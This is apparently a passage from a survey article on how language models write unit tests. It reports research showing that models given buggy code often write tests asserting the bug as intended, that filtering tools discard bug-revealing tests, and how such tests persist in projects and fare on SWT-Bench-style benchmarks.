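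The corrected version is only a yardstick here, since a developer who already had it would not need a test to find the bug.

Zhao and colleagues used this paired design to measure what they call misguidance, in which faulty code leads a model to treat the fault as intended. They used the same 318 Defects4J methods and 13 model settings as in their work on coverage and mutation scores. Each prompt also included the class's fields, constructor and other methods, so a model could infer the method's purpose from more than the faulty lines.

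### How one bug led to a wrong assertion

The earlier example, a Java method that compares two pieces of text, is `StringUtils.equals`. Defects4J lists its bug as Lang-14. The two types of text are `String`, which a program cannot change, and `StringBuilder`, which it can.

The faulty version relies on the `equals` method that every `String` already has, which returns true only if the other text is also a `String`. The corrected version compares the characters themselves. Here are two possible assertions about a `String` and a `StringBuilder` that both contain "abc":

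```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Zhao and colleagues gave a model the faulty version, and the model asserted that the result is false, as in the first line. That assertion makes the test fault-enforcing, while the one in the second line is fault-revealing.

The wrong assertion still took some skill, since the model picked an input that exposes the bug and correctly predicted the faulty code's output. But it treated that output as the intended result. A more ordinary test comparing two `String` values would have passed on both the faulty and the correct code, making it weak rather than wrong.

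### How often models assert the fault

These are the average results over the 13 settings, each with about 3,500 tests per version of the code:

| Kind of test | Written from buggy code | Written from corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.98% | 8.51% |
| Fault-enforcing | 3.84% | 0.46% |

When models worked from buggy code, they wrote more tests that assert the buggy behavior than tests that reveal it. When they worked from corrected code, tests that reveal the bug outnumbered tests that assert it by about 18 to one. Most tests did neither. Of the tests written from buggy code, about 58% were weak, and another 35% failed on both versions or did not compile.

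The 2.98% figure understates how well the models found bugs. They wrote about 11 tests per method, and most tests check something unrelated to the bug, but one fault-revealing test is enough to expose it. On average across settings, the tests exposed the bug in 45 of the 318 methods (14%). In 62 methods (20%), at least one test asserted the buggy behavior as correct.

Zhao and colleagues also asked for tests with the body of the method hidden, so that the models saw only its surroundings. The models then exposed the bug in 55 methods, ten more than when they could read the code, and the share of fault-enforcing tests fell to 1.62%. These results support the view that the faulty code itself makes the tests worse. But only 57% of the tests written without the body passed on either version, so hiding the code is not a practical solution by itself. A later section covers attempts to replace the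 code with a description.

The study treats each project's own fix as the correct behavior. Sometimes neither a model nor a person could infer from the code what the developers wanted, so some of the missed bugs were probably impossible to identify. If the models remembered the developers' tests from training, they would tend to write more fault-revealing tests, which would inflate the results.

### The probabilities that models assign to tests

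A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next. Zhao and colleagues used these probabilities to check whether buggy code makes a fault-enforcing test seem more likely to a model. They took finished tests and calculated a "sequence score" for each:

sequence score = sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities ÷ number of tokens

Each probability depends on the code in the prompt and on the earlier tokens of the test. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means the model assigns the test a higher probability. Three open models scored the tests, and none scored tests written by models from its own developer.

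| Scoring model | Fault-enforcing tests, with buggy code | Fault-enforcing tests, with corrected code | Fault-revealing tests, with buggy code | Fault-revealing tests, with corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

All three models assigned higher probability to fault-enforcing tests when the prompt contained the buggy code, and to fault-revealing tests when it contained the corrected code. The differences per token are small but add up over a whole test. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 0.10 makes each token about 10% more likely on average, and a 50-token test about 150 times more likely.

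The text of the test stays the same in this comparison, so only the change in the code can have affected the score. The comparison does not explain why the models follow the code. One possible reason is that a test that agrees with the code beside it is usually a good test, and models have presumably seen many such pairs in training.

### Earlier experiments and a disputed measure

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had already compared correct and incorrect code. They used 470 small Python tasks and 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The incorrect solutions came from the models themselves. Each model wrote tests from five different prompts, with these average results over the three collections of tasks:

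| What the prompt contained | Validity rate | Incorrect solutions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Incorrect code only | 47% | 42% |

The detection rates are far higher than in Defects4J because these tasks are short and many of the faults are easy to trigger, but the pattern is similar. Without a description, replacing correct code with incorrect code reduced detection from 64% to 42%.

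To find out how often models were misguided, Huang and colleagues also counted every test that passed on the incorrect code. The rate was 34.8% for tests written from incorrect code and 26.3% for tests written from correct code. Zhao and colleagues rejected this measure because it includes weak tests. The 26.3% rate illustrates the problem, since the models that wrote those tests had not seen the bug and could not have been misled by it. The difference between the two rates may still reflect some misguidance. The results in the table do not depend on this measure.

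Huang and colleagues also tried almost 1,000 bugs from real projects, but the models wrote no correct tests for most of them, and the analysis covers only 41. The share of bugs detected fell from 13.5% with correct code to 7.1% with incorrect code when a detection counted only if every test for the task was correct. If one correct test is enough, the share fell only from 35.3% to 31.0%. The evidence from real projects was therefore weak until the Defects4J study.

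Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, took tests from 24 Java projects and asked models whether a given assertion was correct. One comparison used only correct assertions, each shown with either correct code or code containing an injected fault. A model that judged by the intended behavior would accept the assertions equally often in both cases. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the assertions shown with correct code but only 47% of those shown with faulty code, and DeepSeek V3 fell from 55% to 39%.

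When the researchers asked a model why it had rejected one correct assertion, it answered that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the faulty code. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the measured acceptance rates. The models also rejected many correct assertions when shown correct code, sometimes on the grounds that the assertions were too vague, so the drop in acceptance from correct to faulty code is more informative than either rate alone.

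Names also provided information about intent. In a separate experiment with developer-written tests, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced meaningful names with generic ones such as `test0` and `var0`. GPT-4o-mini's share of correct judgments fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. A test called `shouldThrowForExistingPath` has part of the expected result in its name, whereas tests from older generators such as EvoSuite usually lack such clues.

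### Tests written after the model's own code

Coding agents often write a function and then test it in the same session. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, imitated this with five models and three collections of Python tasks. They generated ten solutions per task, discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest. The bugs were therefore harder to find than average. Each model then wrote tests either in a conversation that already contained the task description and the faulty solution, or in a new conversation that contained only the description.

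Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models and ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points. Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains it. Average line coverage was between 95% and 99% in both cases, and some of the prompts that produced the most tests led to fewer detected faults than the description alone.

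The assertions are the more likely cause. The study separately counted how often a test made the faulty program behave differently from the reference, regardless of what the test expected. Tests written from the description were often less likely than the others to do this, but they detected more faults. Similarly, the earlier study of model-written Python code found that tests often triggered a fault without detecting it.

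The two research groups disagree about whether it helps to supply a description along with the faulty code. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the description raised detection from 42% to 63%. In Konstantinou and colleagues' 2026 study, it added only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The selection of hard faults may explain part of the difference, since a description is more likely to reveal an obvious fault than a subtle one.

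Leaving the code out of the prompt worked better even when the description was poor. On one collection, the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, and tests written from these alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions and the code. But all of these tasks came with some description of the intended behavior, which a developer with an old, undocumented function may not have. Even without the code in the prompt, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults.

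### Whether more capable models resist faulty code

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, might seem more likely to notice a bug. Zhao and colleagues found that they were more easily misled:

| Test-writing models | Fault-revealing, from buggy code | Fault-enforcing, from buggy code | Fault-revealing, from corrected code | Fault-enforcing, from corrected code |
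|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 3.51% | 2.94% | 7.96% | 0.44% |
| With reasoning | 2.54% | 4.61% | 8.99% | 0.47% |

Given buggy code, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini produced one of the highest shares of fault-enforcing tests (5.20%) and the lowest share of fault-revealing ones (1.44%). Across the 13 settings, the share of fault-enforcing tests from buggy code correlated with the share of fault-revealing tests from corrected code (0.72). Skill at predicting what code will do could explain both shares, because it helps a model write precise assertions, which are useful when the code is correct but harmful when it is buggy.

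With only 13 settings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Zhao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 between the numbers of these tests, but this is partly because some models write more tests of every kind.

The models in the table also differ in more than reasoning, so a cleaner comparison comes from Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were each run with and without it. When the models were given buggy code, reasoning raised the share of fault-enforcing tests from 3.55% to 4.14% for Claude and from 3.22% to 3.92% for Gemini. When they were given corrected code, it slightly lowered the share of fault-revealing tests, from 8.49% to 8.17% for Claude and from 7.72% to 7.41% for Gemini. This is fair evidence that reasoning made these two models follow faulty code more closely, but not that it gave them a better mix of tests when the code was correct.

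Huang and colleagues, working with older models, found no strong link between how well a model writes code and how easily incorrect code misleads it. In a later revision of their 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues added GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. It accepted 92% of correct assertions beside correct code and 65% beside faulty code. Both rates were higher than GPT-4o-mini's, but the drop between them was twice as large. A more capable model can therefore make fewer mistakes overall and still rely on the code just as much.

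Instructions helped little while the faulty code remained in the prompt. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy did not change the pattern. Zhao and colleagues told models to look for bugs first and to write tests as if those bugs had been fixed, but 3.85% of the tests were fault-enforcing and 3.06% were fault-revealing. In the 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues, detection with either step-by-step reasoning or self-checking was about 13 points lower than with tests written from the description alone.

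These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, except for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the 2026 study, so they do not establish how the strongest current models behave. They are still a reason not to assume that the problem disappears as coding scores rise.

### Tools that discard failing tests

A model may write a fault-revealing test that the developer never sees, because many tools keep only the tests that pass on the current code.

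Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, examined this with 287 faulty programs that students had written for four exercises in an introductory Python course. They compared three tools:

- GitHub Copilot wrote tests without running them.
- CoverAgent discarded tests that failed or did not raise coverage, and its prompts discouraged the model from writing similar ones.
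- CoverUp sent failures back to the model to repair.

They then ran the test suites on the faulty programs and on reference solutions, and recovered the attempts that CoverAgent and CoverUp had rejected.

| Result | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a finished suite | 287 | 287 | 91 |
| Finished suites that revealed the bug | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished suites that enforced the bug | 12 | 171 | 62 |
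| Finished suites that passed on both versions | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Finished suites that failed on both versions | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected attempts that revealed the bug | none rejected | 470 | 400 |
| Rejected attempts that failed on both versions | none rejected | 1,296 | 235 |

CoverAgent and CoverUp together rejected 870 test attempts that would have exposed a bug. Of their finished suites, 60% and 68% respectively treated the buggy behavior as correct, compared with 4% of Copilot's. Mathews and Nagappan conclude that filtering out such tests makes a suite more likely to confirm a bug.

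That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the filter keeps only suites that pass on the faulty program, and most of Copilot's did not. Of the 27 Copilot suites that did pass, 12 (44%) enforced the bug. Most of the harm therefore comes from discarding useful tests, and less from creating bad ones.

The filter also spares developers false alarms. Only about a quarter of the attempts that CoverAgent rejected revealed a bug, and the rest failed on the reference solution too. For CoverUp, almost two-thirds of the rejected attempts revealed a bug, so showing them to a developer would have been much more useful.

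One of the smaller examples is a function called `find_sum` that mistakenly adds 1 to every sum. Copilot wrote a test asserting that the sum of 0 and 0 is 1. The function's name makes the intention fairly clear, but there was no description to confirm it. A filter that keeps only passing tests would keep this test and reject one asserting that the sum is 0.

The researchers found the same behavior with a bug from SymPy, a Python mathematics library. From January 2016 to May 2019, SymPy's Morse code table left out the first dot in the code for the digit 1. When the researchers ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on the faulty code, both tools discarded the tests that involved encoding a 1.

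Repairing tests has a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues returned error messages to the models and let them revise their tests for three rounds. When the prompt contained buggy code, this added about 18 fault-revealing tests per setting but 32 fault-enforcing ones. Fault-enforcing tests can last a long time. In simulations by Charoosaei and colleagues, 83–91% of pairs of a fault and a test that accepts it survived to the end of the studied history.

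### A high detection rate when the prompt describes the bug

In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write one test for each of 29 real Python bugs. These tests revealed 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing tests revealed five (17%). The two sets of tests had similar line and branch coverage.

The results differ because the models had different information. A search program added up to three related documents to each prompt, drawn from material that included a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. A patch lists the lines that a developer removed and the lines that replaced them, so it shows where the bug is and what the code should do. For the shipping function, it would show `>` changing to `>=`, which makes a test with an order of exactly 50 the obvious choice. In the Defects4J experiment, the models had to find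 the bug and infer the right behavior from the faulty code, and they succeeded for 14% of the methods.

The comparison with human tests is also uneven, because developers wrote those tests before the bug was found or without it in mind. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and state that the model's advantage disappears when it has no information about the bug. They recommend generating tests when a developer fixes a bug, to stop it from returning.

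The result is useful for that purpose, though with 29 bugs the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 83%. Telling the model the right behavior is not always enough, since it still failed to write a working test for nine of the bugs.

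## Simulations of generated tests in changing projects

A generated test that passes usually joins the project's test suite and runs again after every later change. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated what happens when such a test is wrong, using the histories of three open-source Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (IBM's software for quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

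### How the simulation worked

The study started with 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. All had been merged, and each contained lines that the existing tests did not cover. The study treated the merged code as correct and simulated the developer making a mistake in it.

1. A program injected 60,780 faults, one at a time, into the functions that the pull requests changed and into neighboring methods. Typical faults swapped an operator or altered a constant, like typing `>` for `>=` in the shipping function.
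2. The project's own tests ran on each faulty version. The researchers discarded every fault that these tests caught, on the assumption that nobody would have merged it.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model and the only one in the study, saw the correct and faulty functions together. It had up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the first and failed on the second. The researchers dropped the faults that it could not expose, since some of them do not change the program's behavior at all.
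4. The same model then wrote a regression test without seeing the correct version. It had the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it. It aimed the test at the changed lines and revised it for up to six turns, until it passed on the faulty code.
5. The researchers ran the final test on the faulty and the correct code and sorted it into one of the four kinds.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
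|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, one per remaining fault | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In step 3, the model's tests exposed all of these faults. Once the model no longer had access to the correct version, its tests exposed fewer than 5% of them, and it was several times more likely to write a test that asserted the faulty behavior.

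In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings crashed. The model wrote a test asserting that this call should raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3–9% of the fault-revealing tests.

The exact shares are uncertain because a minority of pull requests produced most of the fault-enforcing tests. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 26%. It is much more certain that fault-enforcing tests were more common than fault-revealing ones, since the whole interval for the former lies above the interval for the latter in all three projects.

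At least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test in 92 of the 145 pull requests (63%). The percentage is high partly because each pull request received about 400 injected faults and so had many chances to produce such a test.

### Following the tests through later changes

The researchers then tracked 2,480 pairs, each consisting of a fault and the test that enforced it, through up to 49 later pull requests. At each pull request, they put the same fault into the newer code and ran the test with and without the fault. The median pair covered four to nine months of real development, depending on the project.

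In a second simulation, Charoosaei and colleagues let faults accumulate. They started from one pull request and went through the later ones, adding a randomly chosen fault and its test at each one where a suitable pair existed. By the end, the code held 10 to 13 faults on average, and more than 20 in the longest runs. They describe this as a deliberately harsh stress test, not a model of how real faults accumulate.

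| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault at a time: test still enforced it at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| One fault at a time: later changes rewrote the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| One fault at a time: a developer's test caught it at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Accumulated faults: caught by the project's tests, at least | 30.3% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
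| Accumulated faults: caught by the project's tests, at most | 57% | 34% | 41% |

Only seven of the 2,480 pairs ended because a generated test began to detect the fault, and in each case newer code happened to crash on it. When faults accumulated, generated tests still enforced 83–92% of them at the end. The other faults in the code hardly ever affected a test.

The last two rows differ because some faults made a developer's test fail only when all the others were present. The researchers couldn't tell which fault was responsible, so they left these faults out of the lower figure.

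The persistence result follows partly from the method. Nobody in the simulation looks for the fault, fixes it or deletes the test, and the researchers put the fault back after every change. A test could stop enforcing its fault only if a later change happened to rewrite the code or alter the behavior that the test checks. This was uncommon, so a project can't rely on ordinary development to remove these tests. The simulation doesn't show how long a real bug would last, since users report bugs and developers fix them.

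### The cost of fixing a fault that a test enforces

Once a programmer corrects the shipping function, `test_50_pays_5` starts to fail. The programmer has to investigate the failure and might undo the fix. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) gave an early warning that generated tests could hinder repairs in this way.

A coding agent may have the same difficulty. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5-mini a bug report and a generated test that rejects the correct fix. In 474 such cases, the agent fixed 40.9% of the bugs, compared with 44.5% when it had only the report. The difference is about 17 fixes, and some of it may be chance because the agent ran only once per case. The tests were generated from bug reports rather than faulty code, so they only roughly approximate fault-enforcing tests.

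Developers may delete a fault-enforcing test. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted tests that failed after a change more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code was gone. Deleting a fault-enforcing test is the right decision, so developers might lose only the time they spend investigating it. Charoosaei and colleagues did not measure that time, and *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) lists the long-run effort of maintaining agent-written tests as an open question.

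### How the design affects the numbers

Step 2 removed every fault that the projects' tests could already catch, which was 59% of the testable faults in SciPy, 54% in Qiskit and 16% in pandas. The projects' tests later caught only 14–30% of the accumulated faults, but they had initially missed all of these faults, so the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the tests catch overall.

The same choice raises the share of fault-enforcing tests. Of all the testable faults, including those that the projects' tests caught, only about 1.5% (Qiskit) to 9% (pandas) led to a fault-enforcing test. The published range of 8–17% applies to faults that the existing tests missed. Step 3 probably raises the shares of both fault-enforcing and fault-revealing tests, because it removes the faults that are hardest for any test to detect.

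Like many real tools, the generator had up to six turns to produce a test that passes on the code it was given. A test that passes on faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing. All the fault-revealing tests are therefore attempts that were still failing after the sixth turn, and a real tool would have discarded them. Among the tests a project would keep, which exclude these and the invalid tests, the fault-enforcing share is higher than the published one, at about 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

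The rule also explains much of the imbalance between fault-enforcing and fault-revealing tests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with buggy Java code, which had no such rule, fault-enforcing tests were only slightly more common. The comparison is only rough because the code, bugs and models were different. Charoosaei and colleagues did not run their simulation without the rule, and they recommend that future work do so.

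The simulated developer accepts every passing test without reading it, as only some real developers do. Charoosaei and colleagues say that skipping review is common in "vibe coding", where people build software by prompting a model and largely trust what it produces. They cite *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), which reviewed 101 non-academic sources. Of 132 descriptions of how people checked generated code, 36% involved skipping the checks and 18% involved uncritical trust, but 29% described manual testing or editing.

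Human review would help, though perhaps not by much. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with a description and a generated assertion. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If reviewers did equally well on the pandas tests, the share of accepted tests that enforce faults would fall from 29% to about 22%, and the reviewers would also reject about a quarter of the harmless tests.

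Some fault-enforcing tests, such as the SciPy test that requires a default call to fail, should be easier to spot than the incorrect assertions in the experiment. Others would be harder, because the programmers there had correct code to compare with the assertion, whereas a fault-enforcing test matches the faulty code beside it.

The injected faults were also artificial, and many of those the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. Real mistakes might be harder to reveal. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that stronger models might enforce faults even more often because they are better at following instructions. Earlier results with reasoning models are consistent with that suspicion, but this simulation did not test it.

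### Tests written for altered programs

Charoosaei and colleagues treated the original code as right and the altered code as wrong. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made similar alterations but treated the new code as right. They wanted to know whether models rely on the code they are given or fall back on familiar programs from their training.

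The study used short Java and Python programs from Project CodeNet, a large public collection, and eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, it kept only the programs that passed all the tests that model had written. These programs were then edited to make 22,374 variants. Some edits changed what the program does, such as ending a loop one step early or replacing a plus with a minus. Others kept the behavior the same, such as renaming a variable, adding an empty "else" or inserting a misleading comment. The model was then given only the variant, in a new session, and wrote a new set of tests.

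| Average result | Original program | Behavior changed | Behavior unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that pass | 100% (by selection) | 66.5% | 78.9% |
| Branch coverage | 76.1% | 60.6% | 69.2% |

One program reads a number *n* and then *n* strings, and counts the distinct strings. A variant reads only *n* − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplied ten different strings and expected 10, although the variant prints 9. This failure was typical. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on a program with changed behavior, 99% passed on the original program and executed the altered code.

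Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on patterns from their training. This is possible, because the programs are public, but the 99% figure is weak evidence for it. The variant differs from the original by about one line, and the model had already written correct tests for the original. A model could produce the same result without remembering anything, either by overlooking the edit or by guessing the program's purpose from the rest of the code. Researchers would need programs that the models cannot have seen to separate these explanations.

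The drop from 100% to 78.9% after harmless edits is also hard to interpret, because the researchers selected programs on which a model had succeeded once and do not report a second run on the unchanged code. Some of those successes were surely luck. The researchers had to run Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,155 Python programs to get 100 with fully passing tests, so its pass rate on those 100 would probably have dropped in a second run even without edits. The gap between the two kinds of edit is more informative, since both involved a fresh attempt. The edits that changed behavior were smaller than the harmless ones but lowered the pass rate by 12 points more, so the models did often miss small changes in what the code does.

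Whether this is a failing depends on what the programmer meant. The test that expects 10 is wrong if reading *n* − 1 strings is a new requirement, but it reveals a fault if the change was a mistake. If all the behavior changes are counted as mistakes, about 20% of the tests for the changed programs revealed a fault, far more than the 2.4–4.8% in the simulation. The programs were simpler than those in the simulation, and nobody had removed the easy faults. Haroon and colleagues also asked for repairs only when tests did not compile, so the models did not keep revising a failing assertion until it agreed with the code. They did not run the passing tests on the original programs, so their results do not show how many tests enforced the change.

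### When recording current behavior is right

A test that records what the code does now is useful if the code is sound and should stay as it is. The clearest case is refactoring, where a programmer reorganizes code without meaning to change its behavior. Harman and colleagues suggest generating tests from the old version, running them on the new one and then discarding them. Even a fault-enforcing test is useful here, because it can reveal an unintended change, such as a different fee for an order of 50. Since the test is then discarded, it can't obstruct a later fix.

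For the same reason, keeping good tests through a refactoring is better than generating new ones. Haroon and colleagues ran the original tests to confirm that their harmless edits preserved behavior. All of the original tests still passed, while about a fifth of the newly generated tests failed.

If a test will be kept, Harman and colleagues recommend asking an engineer whether it should pass. They expect this to take seconds, but the experiment with Python programmers suggests that an engineer who looks only briefly will miss many wrong assertions.

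When a change is meant to alter behavior, a test recorded from the earlier version can show only that the behavior is different. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for generated tests that pass before a change and fail after it. They asked engineers about 41 such failures, and the engineers confirmed eight as bugs.

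## Benchmarks of tests written from bug reports

A bug report describes what the program should have done, which the faulty code does not. For example, a customer of the shop might write: "My order came to exactly 50 and I paid 5 for shipping, but your site promises free shipping from 50." In several benchmarks, a model receives a report like this and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a test that reproduces the bug. The test must be fail-to-pass, meaning that it fails before the developers' fix and passes after it.

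The model can take the expected result from the bug report instead of inferring it from the faulty code, which avoids the main problem with testing existing code. A test that copies the faulty behavior passes before the fix and gets no credit, so the score directly counts the tests that reveal the fault.

Writing a test from a bug report is easier than finding an unknown bug, because the report establishes that a bug exists and often describes an input that triggers it. When Zhao and colleagues gave models only the faulty Java code, the models' tests exposed the bug in 14% of methods. The scores below are much higher, but they measure how well a model turns a bug report into a test, not how well it finds unreported bugs.

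### SWT-Bench and its 2024 scores

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark of this kind, gives models the same GitHub issues as SWE-bench but asks for tests instead of fixes. The tests must fail on the original code and pass once the developers' fix is applied. The full benchmark has 1,983 issues from 12 popular Python projects, but most evaluations use either the Lite subset, which has 276 issues, or the Verified subset, whose issues people have checked by hand. *TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues, 2024) applies the same fail-to-pass requirement to 449 tasks.

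A model succeeds on an issue if at least one of its tests fails before the fix and passes after it, and none of its tests fails after the fix. The model can check that a test fails on the current code, but it can't check that the test will pass after the fix, because the fix doesn't exist yet. The test may also be failing for an irrelevant reason, such as a misspelled variable. The best system in 2024 wrote a test that failed on the faulty code for 46.4% of the issues, but one that also passed after the fix for only 19.2%.

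The projects' existing tests also show the limits of coverage. On average, they executed 70% of the lines that the fix would change, yet almost none failed because of the bug.

The 2024 scores on Lite were low. GPT-4 reproduced 3.6% of the issues from a single prompt, partly because more than half of its answers were not valid edits to the project's files. A less strict format for edits raised this to 9.4%. LIBRO, a system that writes several tests and picks the most promising one, reached 14.1%. SWE-agent, a coding agent designed to fix bugs, reached 15.9%, or 18.5% when instructed to run its tests before submitting them.

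SWE-agent was no more likely to write a successful test for an issue it had fixed than for one it hadn't. It wrote successful tests for 44 of the issues and correct fixes for 50, but only seven issues were in both groups, where chance alone would have produced about eight.

### Scores since 2024

Later scores come from the SWT-Bench leaderboard, *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025), a blog post by LogicStar, a company that helped create the benchmark.

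| System | Model | Subset | Issues reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | GPT-4 | Lite | 3.6% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | GPT-4 | Lite | 18.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lite | 28.3% |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | Lite | 38.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | Lite | 38.0% |
| e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lite | 52.5% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | Lite | 58.4% |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | Verified | 45.5% |
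| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | Verified | 62.4% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | Verified | 70.3% |
| LogicStar | Several | Verified | 84% |

On Lite, the best score in the table roughly tripled, from 18.5% to 58.4%. The 84% score on Verified is not directly comparable with the 18.5% on Lite, because the same system scores between 7 and 24 points higher on Verified.

The leaderboard also lists a system from Mistral AI at 89.1%. That system appears to write stand-alone scripts instead of adding tests to the project's test framework, so its score is not comparable with the others.

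Some newer systems are designed to avoid copying the bug. AssertFlip is based on the observation that models are better at writing tests that pass than tests that fail for the right reason. It has the model write a passing test that captures the buggy behavior, then reverses the assertion. For the shop, the passing test would be something like `test_50_pays_5`. ReProAgent has the model locate the bug, work out its cause and plan the test before writing it.

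### Gains from models and gains from agents

Both the models and the agents improve across the table. An agent here is the software around the model that controls its input, its tools and its number of retries. Comparisons that change only the model or only the agent are more informative.

Replacing OpenHands, a general coding agent, with ReProAgent while keeping GPT-5-mini as the model added 20 points on Lite and 8 on Verified. So about half of the rise on Lite since 2024 came from agent design. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* also used GPT-5-mini and OpenHands, on issues from Verified. The agent reproduced 60.5% of the issues when it only wrote tests and 72.3% when it also wrote a fix in the same session. A procedure that repeatedly strengthened the test and the fix reached 78.9%.

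Changing the model matters about as much. ReProAgent's average over the two subsets was 64.4% with GPT-5-mini but 50.4% with GLM-4.6, the weakest of the four models that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried. In 2024, SWE-agent's score ranged from 0.7% with Mixtral 8x22B to 16.3% with Mistral Large 2. On Microsoft's *Test Generation* leaderboard, four newer models using GitHub Copilot's agent scored between 44.0% and 60.4% on similar tasks in a Microsoft programming language for business software.

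LogicStar's 84% doesn't fit either kind of comparison, because LogicStar combined several agents and models with its own code-analysis tools, and the previous best score, 75.8%, came from the OpenHands team. The 84% is good evidence of what a well-funded system could do in September 2025, but not of how well any one model writes tests.

The OpenHands Index compares models using the same agent, with SWT-Bench as its testing task. In January 2026, OpenHands (2026) compared nine models and found that Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at writing tests. Three months after the launch, Michelini and Neubig added newer models in a follow-up, *The OpenHands Index*, and found Claude far ahead of the others on testing, while many models did well at fixing Python issues.

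Memorization may also inflate the scores of newer models, since the developers' fixes and tests are public. Mündler and colleagues compared GPT-4's results on issues from before and after its training cut-off and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference, but the check was not very sensitive because few issues came after the cut-off. All of the original issues predate the training of models from 2025 or 2026, so some of the rise in scores could come from memorization.

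### Why fail-to-pass is not enough

A fail-to-pass test has shown that it can tell the faulty code from one particular fix. A coding agent needs more than this, because it uses tests to judge fixes that are not yet known to be right. Suppose three people propose fixes for the shop:

- The reference fix changes `>` to `>=`.
- Another correct fix does the same and also reports an error if the total is negative.
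- A wrong fix makes shipping free for everyone.

Each suite in the next table would count as a success on SWT-Bench because it fails on the faulty code and passes with the reference fix.

| What the suite asserts | Reference fix | Other correct fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of 50 pays 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An order of 50 pays 0, and an order of −10 pays 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
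| An order of 50 pays 0, and an order of 20 pays 5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Checking only the order of 50 is too lax, because the wrong fix passes. Adding the order of −10 catches the wrong fix but makes the suite too strict. A correct fix now fails because it handles a negative total differently, even though the shop never specified what should happen in that case. Only the suite with the order of 20 gives the right result for all three fixes.

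*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a SymPy bug that left out the brackets around certain denominators, which changed the meaning of the printed formula. The developers corrected the check that decides when to print brackets. A plausible but wrong fix instead simplified the formula before printing, which hid the bug. One generated test asserted only that the output differed from the known wrong output, and it passed with both fixes. Another asserted the exact output for two formulas and passed only with the correct fix.

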